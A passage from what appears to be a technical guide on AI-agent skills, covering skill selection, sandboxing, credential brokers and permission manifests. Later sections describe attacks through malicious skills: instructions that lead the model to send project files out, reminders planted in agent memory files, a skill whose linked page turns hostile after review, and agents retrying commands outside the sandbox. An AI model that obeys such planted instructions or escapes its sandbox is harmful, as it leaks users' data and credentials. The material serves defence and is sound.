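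The host has no rule for choosing between skills with different names, but it can still intervene. To find when the outcome becomes fixed, Yan and colleagues compared nearly identical set-ups. In 79 combinations of a skill pair and a model, two such set-ups led the agent to open different skills first. Opening the similar skill first lowered fidelity on the installed skill's exclusive functions by 9.4 points. In 97% of the runs that began this way, the agent had not yet changed any file, so there was still time to redirect it.

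They did this with a pre-tool hook, a small program that the host runs before each tool call and that can refuse the call. For P and P2, it would work as follows:

1. The agent tries to open P2, either through the host's skill tool or by reading or running a file in P2's folder.
2. If the agent hasn't opened P yet, the hook refuses and tells it to use P.
3. Once the agent is using P, the hook refuses further attempts to open P2.

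The message doesn't mention the letterhead or any other core function. The agent has to get those from P's own instructions.

The test covered the 187 combinations in which a model had opened the similar skill first in the main experiment, about a fifth of the total. Each ran with and without the guard, in random order, and 148 of them ran both ways a second time. The agent switched to the installed skill after 96% of 179 refusals. Across all 670 runs, the guard raised fidelity on exclusive functions by 9.1 points. The gain was 17.8 points where the agent tried the similar skill first both with and without the guard. Task completion did not change significantly.

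This is strong evidence that the guard works, because the researchers assigned it at random. However, the 9.1-point gain applies to combinations already at risk, and an average pair would gain less. The guard may also do more than correct the first choice. In the main experiment, the order in which Opus 5 opened the skills made no difference, since it often read both. Opus 5 still gained 12.8 points from the guard in runs where it tried to open the similar skill first, probably because the hook also kept it from reading the second skill's text for the rest of the run.

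The hook needs a way to determine which skill is right. In the experiment, every request was meant for the installed skill, but a real user might want P for clients and P2 for private letters. Yan and colleagues suggest that hosts save the decision once for each pair of skills, much as a lockfile saves a version. For P and P2, the saved decision would also need to specify when each skill applies, or the user would have to override it for private letters.

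### How far the results reach

Everything had to run offline, which excluded about half of the installed skills in the confirmed pairs. Skills that call a web service, such as R, could not be tested, and running the wrong skill might have more serious consequences in those cases. The sessions were also simpler than many real ones, with one or two third-party skills besides those that come with Claude Code.

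GPT-6 Astra chose the core functions, wrote the tasks and judged 594 of the 921 main functions, while scripts checked the other 327. Two of the researchers checked samples of each step and mostly agreed with the model, though not closely enough to rule out errors in individual cases. The model's judging doesn't seem to have caused the drop in fidelity, which was 4.2 points on the functions that scripts checked and 1.2 on those that the model judged.

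Most combinations ran only once, but 512 ran two or three times. In 88.9% of comparisons between those repeats, the result was the same for whether the agent used the installed skill. That is consistent enough for averages over hundreds of pairs but not for predicting a single session.

A smaller check on Codex suggests that the problem isn't limited to Claude Code. With three OpenAI models and 193 pairs, a similar skill lowered the use of the installed skill by 18.2 points, versus 20.1 on Claude Code for the same pairs. Fidelity on the first three exclusive functions fell by 3.4 points, versus 4.6 on Claude Code, and task completion again did not fall. The check covered the main effects, so it is unknown how well the guard would work on Codex.

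### What happens in a large library

With two hundred skills, the model has to choose among many more descriptions, most of them irrelevant to the task. Song and Wei (2026) tested how this affects task completion in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*. From SkillsBench, a collection of 88 tasks with matching skills, they kept the tasks in which every matching skill raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. This left 21 tasks for Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Sonnet 4.6. They gave the agent only the helpful skills at first, then libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that included them.

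The average pass rate fell by 8, 14 and 21 points. In one task, counting coins in a Mario video, a skill called `video-frame-extraction` sounded more suitable than the helpful ones, and the agent used it in all 26 runs. Song and Wei call this shadowing. Their term also covers the case in which the agent gives up on skills altogether:

| What the agent used | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, helpful skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
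|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only helpful skills | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| No skill | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |
| At least one other skill | 0% | 8.9% | – | 9% |

The pass rate can fall because the agent chooses differently or because it works less well after the same choice, perhaps distracted by the longer list. Song and Wei separate the two by holding the original shares fixed and changing only the pass rates. With the rounded figures in the table, the second effect is

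0.88 × (0.52 − 0.45) + 0.12 × (0.12 − 0.07) ≈ 0.07

The overall pass rates are

Helpful skills only: 0.88 × 0.52 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.47

202 skills: 0.526 × 0.45 + 0.385 × 0.07 + 0.089 × 0.09 ≈ 0.27

The total loss is about 0.20, which leaves 0.13 for the changed choices. The published values are 0.21 for the total, 0.07 for the longer context and 0.14 for shadowing.

The 95% interval for the effect of shadowing runs from 0.06 to 0.26, which is good evidence that poor selection does harm. For the longer context, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.25. Song and Wei conclude that this effect is small, but the data are also consistent with an effect larger than that of shadowing. For Sonnet alone, the estimated effect was higher for context (0.11) than for shadowing (0.04), with wide intervals for both.

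The two models also failed in different ways. The share of Haiku's runs that used no skills rose from 19.1% to 65.9%. Sonnet kept using skills, but 14.0% of its runs with the largest library included a skill that wasn't among the helpful ones.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, treats the 21-point drop as a conditional case study rather than the typical effect of a large library, because it was measured on tasks where the skills had already helped. That seems right, though other studies also find that performance falls as libraries grow. Most of them find that agents overlook skills more often than they pick the wrong ones. In *Skill-Use* (2026), the visible drop came when the library grew from one skill to ten, and wrong choices were rare except among skills with broad, overlapping descriptions.

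There is no agreed size at which a skill library becomes too large. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites an experiment in which selection accuracy fell from 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. In *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash chose none of the right skills in 80% of samples with only 26 or 27 distracting skills present.

Claude Code's limit on the skill list can make matters worse. According to Anthropic, the list can take up 1% of the context window by default. If it doesn't fit, Claude Code keeps all the names but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least, so a newly installed skill could be among the first to lose its description. Yan and colleagues found that under the default limit, 95.8% of the lists for Opus 5 with both skills installed would have lost at least one of the two descriptions they were comparing.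 They raised the limit for their experiment, so users with the default limit may get worse choices than the results suggest.

### Narrowing the choice

The most effective remedy is to show the model fewer skills. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports that hiding only the irrelevant descriptions largely restored skill use. Asking the agent to plan its skill use while it still saw the whole list was less effective. However, a subset chosen in advance may omit a skill the task turns out to need.

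In Claude Code, a user can do this by hand. The `/skill-doctor` command shows how often each skill is used and how much context it takes up. The `skillOverrides` setting can turn a skill off, reduce it to its name, or hide it from the model while leaving it available as a slash command. The last option would suit P2, because the model would see only P but the user could still call P2 for a private letter. The setting doesn't cover skills from plugins, which the user has to manage through the plugin menu.

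Users can also set rules in Claude Code that block the model from using a particular skill. But models sometimes read skill files directly, so a user who must keep P2 out of a task should remove its folder from anywhere the agent can read, or use a hook that also covers file access.

Hiding P2 doesn't remove instructions that the agent has already loaded, and these may influence later work with P. The user can start a new session, or an author can add `context: fork` to a skill's header, which makes Claude Code give the skill's instructions to a subagent that doesn't receive the earlier conversation. This suits a self-contained job such as converting a named file, but a subagent running P wouldn't have the user's request, made two messages earlier, for the short version of the report.

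## Choosing a sandbox for untrusted skill code

Hiding P2 settles which converter the model uses, but the user still knows little about Q, whose code came from a stranger. Q has its own environment and output folder. This command runs one harmless line in that environment to show what else Q's code can see:

```
~/skill-envs/draw-charts/bin/python -c \
  "import os; print(os.listdir(os.path.expanduser('~')))"
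```

The output lists everything in the user's home folder, because Q still runs under the user's account. K-Dense's *The Sandboxed AI Scientist* points out that code an agent runs without a sandbox also has the user's cloud credentials and access to the SSH agent, a program that logs in to other computers with the user's keys. The launcher from the previous section withholds environment variables from Q, but Q can still read a key the user keeps in a file.

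### Building first, running second

Q's author may be able to run code even before the user draws a chart, when Q's packages are installed. If a Python package comes only as source code, `pip` builds it during installation, which runs the package's own build code. An npm package can include scripts that npm runs during installation. The options `pip install --only-binary :all:` and `npm install --ignore-scripts` avoid this, but some packages don't work without these steps. Even with these options, a package's code still runs as soon as Q imports it.

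Installation needs the network, while most jobs need the user's files. A thief needs both, something worth taking and a way to send it out. For a stage *s*, let *data(s)* be the private data the code can read and *routes(s)* the outside addresses it can reach. Theft within that stage requires

data(s) ≠ ∅ and routes(s) ≠ ∅

If the agent installs and runs Q in one go, both conditions hold. The user can separate them by using two sandboxes in turn:

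| Stage | What the code can read | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The skill's folder and lockfile | Package registries |
| Run P or Q | The input file for the job | Nothing |
| Run R | The text of the request | R's web service |

The build sandbox contains no keys and no home folder, so hostile installation code has nothing private to send. P and Q then run without network access. R needs some data and network access in the same stage, so it needs the extra protection described below.

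Files still pass between the stages. A hostile package installed during the build is still present during the run, so the run's sandbox has to be as strict as if nobody had checked the build. If Q can write to its own environment during the run, it can also leave a copy of the user's data there for the next build, which has network access. To prevent this, the user should make the finished environment read-only and build each new version in an empty directory.

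K-Dense, which publishes the research skills that Kassis and colleagues maintain, gives an example policy for OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox for agents. The policy allows only `pip` and `uv` to connect to PyPI. For production, K-Dense recommends installing the skills while building the sandbox image, so the policy no longer has to allow the npm and GitHub addresses they came from.

Codex's cloud version also has two stages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A setup phase can use the network to install dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default. Secrets are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. A skill therefore can't read them at run time, but installation code has access to both the secrets and the network. Some projects have to expose a credential during setup because their packages come from a private registry. They can use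 a token that can only download packages, to limit the damage if it is stolen.

### Five ways to confine a process

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles these requests and how much of the computer that handler can access.

| Mechanism | Shared with the computer | Main cost | What tends to break |
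|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel and installed programs | Working out the rules | Tools that rely on blocked services |
| Container | The kernel | Building and updating an image | Desktop programs, special hardware |
| User-space kernel | A smaller part of the kernel | Slower file and network work | Programs that need unusual system calls |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | Memory and start-up time | Skills that need graphics processors or other devices |
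| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions it offers | Rebuilding the code | Programs that start other programs, many compiled packages |

Process restrictions let Q run on the user's own system while the kernel blocks some of its requests. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, the bubblewrap tool limits which files the process can see, seccomp filters its system calls, and Landlock can restrict its file access. This is the easiest mechanism to add to the environments the user has already built. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort for Claude Code's version as minimal on macOS and low on Linux.

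The failures can be hard to trace to the sandbox. Anthropic reports that `docker` doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox and that the test runner Jest may hang unless the user turns off its file watcher. Most database drivers can't connect even to an approved address, because the sandbox requires all traffic to go through a proxy that they don't use. If Q read its data from a database, the user might see a network error and wrongly suspect the database server.

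A container suits P better if its conversion program needs particular system libraries. Containers allow outgoing connections by default, so a firewall is needed as well. Anthropic publishes an example for Claude Code that blocks all connections except those on a list. Skills in a container still use the computer's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could expose the whole machine.

A user-space kernel reduces that risk. The best-known one, Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles most of a skill's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. Calculations run at nearly normal speed, but a skill that opens thousands of small files can be much slower.

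A small virtual machine has its own kernel and virtual hardware, and Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation of the options it compares. Firecracker, originally from Amazon, is designed to start such machines quickly. Docker Sandboxes provides them for agents and doesn't require Docker Desktop. The user has to share or copy every file the skill needs. This is inconvenient for large datasets but makes it obvious what the skill can read.

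WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that runs inside another program, the runtime. The code has its own memory and can act only through functions the runtime provides, so it can't open files unless one of those functions allows it. R, a short script that calls one service, would be a good candidate, but P would not, because it starts a separate conversion program.

There is no single figure for how much these mechanisms slow a skill down. For one job, the time is roughly

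total time = *k* × *s* + *w* × *f*

where *k* is the number of times the sandbox starts, *s* the start-up time, *w* the normal working time and *f* the slowdown while the code runs. Firecracker's specification allows at most 125 milliseconds from the command to start a machine until its first program starts. If a task ran Q's script 200 times and started a new machine each time, that alone could add 25 seconds. Keeping one machine for the whole task would reduce the start-up cost to an eighth of a second. Loading Python and copying files take extra time, so the only useful measurement is of the user's own skill, with and without the sandbox.

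For most people, process restrictions are a sensible start. They prevent the most likely harm, which is a skill that looks for keys and sends them elsewhere, and they work with the existing environments. A virtual machine is worth the trouble if the computer holds data the user can't risk exposing, such as patient records.

### Rules for P, Q and R

The choice of mechanism doesn't determine what a skill may touch. The user has to make separate decisions about files, network access and credentials, and the inventory from earlier supplies most of the answers:

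| | P, converts documents | Q, draws charts | R, calls a web service |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read | Its own folder and environment, the document | Its own folder and environment, the data file | Its own folder, the request |
| May write | A new folder for each run | A new folder for each run | A new folder for each run |
| Network | None | None | A broker that connects to one server |
| Credentials | None | None | None, because the broker holds the key |

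In Codex, the user can write such rules as a named profile. This one, for P, follows the format in OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes the feature as a beta version:

```
default_permissions = "convert-documents"

[permissions.convert-documents.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"~/skills/convert-documents" = "read"
"~/skill-envs/convert-documents" = "read"
"~/Documents/reports" = "read"
"~/skill-runs" = "write"

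[permissions.convert-documents.network]
enabled = false
```

The `:minimal` entry covers the system files that common tools need. If P's interpreter or conversion program is in the home folder, it needs its own line. The profile lets P read every report in the folder, so copying the one document into the run folder would be stricter. Long-time Codex users may still have the older `sandbox_mode` setting. If it appears anywhere in the active configuration, Codex uses it and ignores the profile.

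**Network rules** should name the narrowest address that works. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the server name the program requests and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can give code a way to send data out, since anyone can have an account there.

OpenShell can also restrict what a program does at an allowed address. In one of K-Dense's examples, an agent interprets patients' genetic variants. It can read the patient files but not change them, write only to a reports folder and a temporary one, and reach three scientific services through read-only requests. This policy blocks ordinary uploads, which is a large improvement on an open connection. But each lookup still sends the service the variant the agent is asking about, so K-Dense goes too far in concluding that the agent can't leak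 the patient data.

**Credentials** need a different kind of rule. R can't call its service without the key, but R's code doesn't have to see it. A broker is a small program outside the sandbox that adds the key on R's behalf:

1. R sends the broker a request that doesn't contain the key.
2. The broker checks that the request is for R's one server and that it asks for a permitted operation.
3. The broker adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
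4. The broker returns the answer, after making sure that the key doesn't appear in it.

Because R never receives the key, it can't print, store or send it anywhere. It can still use the account for anything the broker accepts, so the second step should allow as little as possible.

Claude Code has a built-in broker, which Anthropic calls masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy substitutes the real key in requests to the hosts the user names. If the user names none, the proxy does this for every allowed domain, so it is worth naming them. The proxy must decrypt traffic to find the placeholder, which requires an experimental setting. Without that setting, the key stays safe but the service rejects R's requests. On macOS, masking works only for environment variables, and Claude Code blocks access to key files instead.

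The built-in version avoids a connection problem with a home-made broker. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to a server on the same computer, so R couldn't reach the user's broker. Codex also blocks local addresses unless the user allows them, and a rule for `127.0.0.1` may also let R reach other local services. A container whose network contains only the broker avoids both problems.

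### One sandbox or several

Suppose the user puts all three skills in one sandbox to save effort. The sandbox then has to allow everything that any of them needs. If *G* is the set of things a skill is allowed to reach, then, leaving aside the skills' own folders,

G(P) = {the document}

G(Q) = {the chart data}

G(R) = {the request, R's server}

G(shared) = {the document, the chart data, the request, R's server}

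In its own sandbox, Q could read the chart data but couldn't send it anywhere. In the shared sandbox, Q can also read the document and reach R's server, a combination of access that no skill needed and no one decided to grant.

| One sandbox for each | What a hostile skill can reach | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Only what that skill needs | A set of rules for every skill |
| Trust level | What the skills in its group need | A few sets of rules |
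| Session | What all the skills in the session need | One set of rules |

Grouping skills by trust level is a reasonable compromise for someone with fifty skills, but the groups should also reflect what the skills need. P and Q could share a sandbox for strangers' skills that work offline. Q might then damage P's output, but neither could send anything out. R should have its own sandbox because it connects to a server and uses an account. The user's own skills can share a sandbox with fewer restrictions.

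Per-program rules don't necessarily separate skills. OpenShell can let one program reach an address and block another, but if P, Q and R all run under the same Python interpreter, a rule for that interpreter applies to all three. Masking in Claude Code doesn't necessarily separate skills either. If Q inherits R's placeholder and can reach R's server, the proxy will add the real key to Q's requests too.

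### What IronClaw and NemoClaw leave exposed

Two variants of the OpenClaw agent place the sandbox boundary differently. IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite, runs individual tools in WebAssembly and limits which files and web addresses they can reach. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs the whole, unmodified agent in a container, with a gateway that filters the agent's connections and keeps credentials away from it.

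Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tried 16 attacks on each agent. Every test began with a fresh copy of a virtual machine, and a monitor in the kernel recorded whether the attack had its effect, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five of the attacks came from a malicious skill and eleven from a person who could send the agent messages. Sorted that way, the results are:

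| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From a malicious skill, out of 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| From a person sending messages, out of 11 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

NemoClaw protected what was outside its boundary. It blocked attempts to harvest credentials, list environment variables, change the agent's program or configuration, and fetch arbitrary web pages. But everything inside the container was still exposed to everything else there, so a malicious skill could read another skill's private log, write to the agent's memory, and download and run more code. NemoClaw would protect R's key if the gateway held it, but Q could still tamper with P's work.

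None of the five skill attacks succeeded against IronClaw, but it blocked only one of them. The other four didn't apply, in some cases because IronClaw lacks the feature the attack would have used. Some skills may not work there for the same reason. The WebAssembly boundary also covers only tools that the agent calls directly, so a tool on an MCP server runs outside it. The testers were also able to change IronClaw's configuration, alter its logs and make it fetch arbitrary web pages even though its tools have a list of allowed addresses.

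Neither agent prevented one user from reading another's session or limited its messages to the intended recipients. Pirch and colleagues used recommended default settings wherever possible, so an expert could probably configure the agents more securely, and the projects may have fixed some of these faults since May 2026. The two designs fail in different places, which is a good reason to combine them, with one boundary around the whole agent to protect the computer and smaller ones inside it to protect skills from each other.

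### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

Most users will start with whatever sandbox their host provides. The two hosts have nearly opposite defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes |
| What does it cover? | Shell commands and the programs they start | File operations, commands and the programs they start |
| Where can code write? | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | The workspace, which includes `/tmp` |
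| Can code use the network? | After approval of each new domain | No |

Neither default distinguishes between skills. In Codex, every command inherits the same limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The profile for P above would also apply to Q, so the user would have to change profiles or start another session to give Q different limits.

Claude Code's automatic mode comes closer to separate network rules. The agent can list the hosts that a command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews the command and the list together. If it approves, those hosts are open only to that command while it runs. R's script could therefore reach its server without giving Q the same access, although this depends on the classifier's judgement.

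MCP servers, hooks and the model's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages all run outside Claude Code's sandbox. If a sandbox rule stops Q's script from reading a key file, the agent can still follow Q's instructions to open that file with its own file tool. To prevent this, the user has to add a matching permission rule for the file tool, or run all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

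Commands can also run outside the sandbox without an attack. If a program the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. The user normally gets a prompt, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry. Someone who has allowed all `python` commands to avoid interruptions could let Q run outside the sandbox this way.

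Two settings close these gaps. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code stop if it can't start the sandbox, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents the second attempt. A downloaded project can include its own settings along with its skills, but Claude Code ignores any that would loosen the sandbox if the user sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` through the `--settings` flag.

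Both hosts protect some of their own files even inside a writable folder. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to a project's `.claude/skills` directory, and Codex makes `.agents`, where a project keeps its Codex skills, read-only. This stops Q's script from quietly rewriting P's instructions there. It can also make a `git` update of the skills fail, so the user has to run it outside the sandbox.

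On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux system for Windows. Codex has a native Windows sandbox, but one of its two modes has weaker network isolation. OpenAI says Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if the system can't enforce the chosen policy.

### Permissions that a skill declares

Writing rules for fifty skills by hand is tedious, so it would help if each skill came with a list of what it needs. The `allowed-tools` field can't serve as that list, because in Claude Code it only removes permission prompts.

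Codex developers have experimented with letting skills declare the permissions they need. One change, *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata (#11658)*, let a skill's `openai.yaml` file list the folders it reads and writes and whether it needs the network, but left enforcement to a later change. Another, *fix(core): skip exec approval for permissionless skill scripts (#13791)*, let scripts from skills that declare no permissions run in the session's existing sandbox without an approval prompt. If Codex still works this way, a skill that declares nothing gets whatever access the session already allows, so the declaration helps an honest author request more access but doesn't restrict a dishonest one.

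*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter system modelled on Android's app permissions. Each skill has a manifest that lists permissions, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`, and specifies whether to allow each action, refuse it or ask the user. Permissions can also have conditions, such as a limit to the workspace. Before the agent uses a tool, a hook works out which permission the action needs and checks it against the manifest. Shell commands can do almost anything, so a small second agent first reads the command and any scripts it mentions, and infers which permissions they need.

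In one example, an attacker adds a "backup" step to a skill that edits Word documents. The backup script sends the document to the attacker's server. The second agent infers that the script needs `POST_WEB`, which isn't in the manifest, and SkillGuard blocks it.

The main test used 50 skills from a public benchmark, each with two malicious versions. One disguised the added instruction as a normal part of the work, and the other inserted it bluntly. With three hosts, that made 150 runs for each kind of attack:

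| Host and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard | Blunt attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| All three | 53 → 31 | 55 → 27 |

The reduction is useful, but SkillGuard cut the number of successful disguised attacks by less than half. Some of those that still succeeded used only permissions the skill legitimately had. The test also automatically approved every request for a declared permission, and a careful user might have refused some of them.

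Codex was the only platform where SkillGuard reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed, from 40 of 41 to 32. SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Runs took 92% longer on Codex but 43% less time on Claude Code, which tended to stop as soon as SkillGuard blocked an action.

The manifests in this experiment were better than a user could expect in practice. Pan and colleagues studied the clean version of each skill and wrote manifests with an average of 7.4 permissions. An attacker who publishes a new skill also writes its manifest and can include `POST_WEB`. Someone therefore has to check whether, for example, a chart-drawing skill has any reason to upload data.

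SkillGuard also makes its decision before a command runs, based partly on a model's reading of the script. If the model misreads the script, SkillGuard does not stop the process once it is running. A manifest would be more useful as a draft for sandbox rules, because the operating system applies those rules to whatever the script actually does.

### What the confinement theorem proves

Bhardwaj, whose solver chose compatible versions in an earlier example, also offers a mathematical guarantee for declared permissions. The model gives each skill an access level for every type of resource, such as the file system or the network:

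NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

An analyzer reads the skill's code and infers the level it needs for each resource type *r*. The skill passes if, for every *r*,

inferred(r) ≤ declared(r)

Under the theorem, if a skill passes, no operation in its code needs more access than the skill declares. The proof starts with a single operation, where the analyzer's estimate must be at least as high as the access the operation actually needs. Combining operations in a sequence, branch or loop adds no new kinds of operation, so the limit also holds for the combination. Repeating this step extends the limit to the whole program.

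Suppose Q declares WRITE for files and NONE for the network. If an update makes Q send data to a server, the analyzer infers WRITE for the network, which is higher than NONE, so Q fails. But if the update only makes Q read R's key file, Q passes, because WRITE for files already covers reading. The model has one level for the whole file system, with no separate levels for the user's chart data and the key.

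The first step of the proof is the hardest to satisfy in practice, because the analyzer has to recognise every operation that needs access. It works from a catalogue of known behaviours, but a script can put together a command or web address only when it runs. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the tool raised no false alarms and had an F1 of 96.15%. Together these imply a recall of about 92.6%, so it missed 20 of the malicious skills. Bhardwaj therefore limits the guarantee to the behaviours in the model and doesn't claim that a skill that passes is harmless.

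A second theorem covers the skill while it runs. It says that a skill can never exceed its declared permissions if the host meets three conditions:

- A skill has no access merely because it runs under the user's account. Everything it can reach, somebody gave it explicitly.
- A skill can't forge a permission.
- The host checks every action against the skill's permissions.

Once a host meets these conditions, the theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately, because the host refuses any action that exceeds the declaration. The first version of Bhardwaj's tool doesn't include such a host. The theorem is most useful as a specification for people who build one.

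When one skill calls another, the model lets the caller pass on only permissions it has, so access can shrink along a chain of calls but never grow. This stops Q from gaining network access by calling a helper. It can also block legitimate tasks. If Q calls P to put a chart in a report, and Q may not read P's letterhead, P can't read it during that call either.

Claude Code without its sandbox fails the first condition, since Q starts with all the user's access. With the sandbox on, it still fails the third, because file tools and MCP servers run outside the sandbox. AlexClaw's *Dynamic Skill Sandbox* describes a design that comes closer to meeting the conditions. AlexClaw gives each skill a signed token that contains only its declared permissions, and the token loses permissions when one skill calls another. However, the skills run in the same Erlang virtual machine as AlexClaw's own code,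 and that machine can't restrict which functions a module calls, so a skill can bypass the permission check.

AlexClaw acknowledges this and considers it acceptable for a single user who controls which code the host loads, but the design isn't enough for a stranger's skill. To meet the third condition, a host like AlexClaw would have to move each skill into a confined process or a WebAssembly runtime that can access anything outside it only through the permission check.

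## Harm a skill can do within its permissions

Suppose R creates and sends invoices through a web service, and the user has confined it as strictly as its job allows. R's script can read only the text of the request, and it can connect only to a broker that holds the key. When the user asks for an invoice to a client, a dishonest R could put a stranger's bank account on the invoice, and the client might pay it. An honest R reads the same text and contacts the same service, so the sandbox can't distinguish between the two.

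Unlike P and Q, R can't do its job offline, so the user can only reduce how much R sees and which operations the broker accepts:

| What a dishonest R could do | Why the sandbox allows it | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the bank account on an invoice | R may create invoices | A broker that accepts only the user's own account number |
| Send a copy to an outsider | R may choose the recipient | A broker that accepts only existing clients |
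| Send the service more text than the job needs | R may read the whole request | A launcher that gives R only the client, amount and date |
| Report success without sending anything | R may write any reply | A look at the service's own records |

Narrow rules catch more harmful actions, but they also block legitimate ones. For example, a broker that accepts only existing clients will stop the user from billing a new one.

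### Instructions that act on the model

R's sandbox confines R's script. R's instructions go into the model's context, and the model usually has wider access than the script:

Reach of R's script = {the request, the broker}

Reach of the model = {the request, the user's project, other skills' results, connected accounts}

Suppose R's SKILL.md contains an instruction to add background from the project's files to the notes on every invoice. The model opens the files with the host's file tool, which in Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, and passes the text to R's script as part of the request. The script then sends it to the permitted service. None of this breaks the rules of R's sandbox, although the script could not have opened those files itself.

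The model may refuse because an invoice doesn't need this information. But the instruction reads like ordinary advice on writing better invoices, and the model can't reliably infer the author's intent.

Some malicious skills contain hardly any code. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a report by VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, describes a finance skill that no antivirus program flagged. The skill's instructions told users to download and run a program during setup, and that program was malware. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, also found skills that used agents to carry out financial schemes, which some kinds of malware detection miss.

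Hostile instructions can also reach the model through a skill that isn't malicious. If R's service returns a client's comments on an invoice, the model reads whatever the client wrote. The database skill in Kassis and colleagues' library tells the agent to treat such responses as untrusted and not to follow instructions in them. This is sensible, but it is just another instruction, and the model may not always follow it.

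### Instructions that outlast the skill

Deleting a skill doesn't necessarily remove its influence. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill whose installer added reminders to two files that OpenClaw loads in every session, one describing the agent's personality and the other containing rules for its behaviour. The reminders may remain after the user deletes the skill's folder.

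The skill's author presented it as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. A hostile author could use the same method to tell the agent to run commands without asking first. This would be hard to detect with ordinary security tools, because no suspicious program has to keep running.

Labels on the notes in the agent's memory prevent accidental mix-ups, but a malicious skill that can write to the memory can also write a false label. The host therefore has to keep skills from editing the labels.

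### How many malicious skills circulate

Several security companies have published counts. Besides VirusTotal, they include Snyk (2026), the software company JFrog, in JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), and the antivirus company ESET, whose figures appear in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). They looked at different collections and counted in different ways:

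| Count | What the company examined | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, February 2026 | More than 3,016 OpenClaw skills | Hundreds with malicious characteristics | A language model analysed each skill, including its scripts |
| Snyk, February 2026 | Public skills | 76 malicious payloads | People reviewed and confirmed them |
| JFrog, May 2026 | Skills on ClawHub and skills.sh | 969 malicious skills | A scan in early 2026, after which JFrog filtered out many false positives |
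| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 skills | More than 3,000 malicious and about 25,000 suspicious | ESET's own analysis and classification |

By ESET's figures, about 0.3% of the skills were malicious and 2.8% suspicious. Gegenhuber, Schrittwieser and Ullrich (2026) report that scanners on individual marketplaces classed up to 46.8% of skills as malicious, which they take as a sign of possible false positives. Much of the gap probably comes from what each scanner counts. The headline of Snyk's study refers to 1,467 malicious payloads, about nineteen times the number its reviewers confirmed.

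VirusTotal separates careless skills from malicious ones. A careless author might leave a password in the code or handle input unsafely, which can hurt the user even though the author isn't trying to steal anything. A total that combines the two groups is a poor measure of how many attackers there are.

An accurate count of malicious skills doesn't measure how many people they harmed. VirusTotal linked 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub user. JFrog compares an npm campaign that leaked 83,000 secrets through eight packages with another that published about 80,000 packages that had no direct payload for users.

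Download figures can overstate how many people a malicious skill reached. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills, but automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. Over two weeks in August 2026, Kassis and colleagues recorded 161,210 downloads of their repository from 15,682 distinct sources, not all of which were people.

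*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a count from November 2026 by the security company Acronis. It is smaller than JFrog's, but it covers only OpenClaw skills that delivered malware, so it doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. All these companies sell security products and have some interest in reporting large numbers, so the counts that people checked or filtered deserve the most weight. Even those counts leave little doubt that at least hundreds of malicious skills are in circulation.

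### Approving once and running many times

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how a skill can pass review and become dangerous later. It published a skill that claimed to build web pages. The skill's files contained no harmful code, but they referred the agent to a documentation page on a site AIR controlled. The page was harmless during the review. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried rated the skill as safe, and a popular skill collection accepted it.

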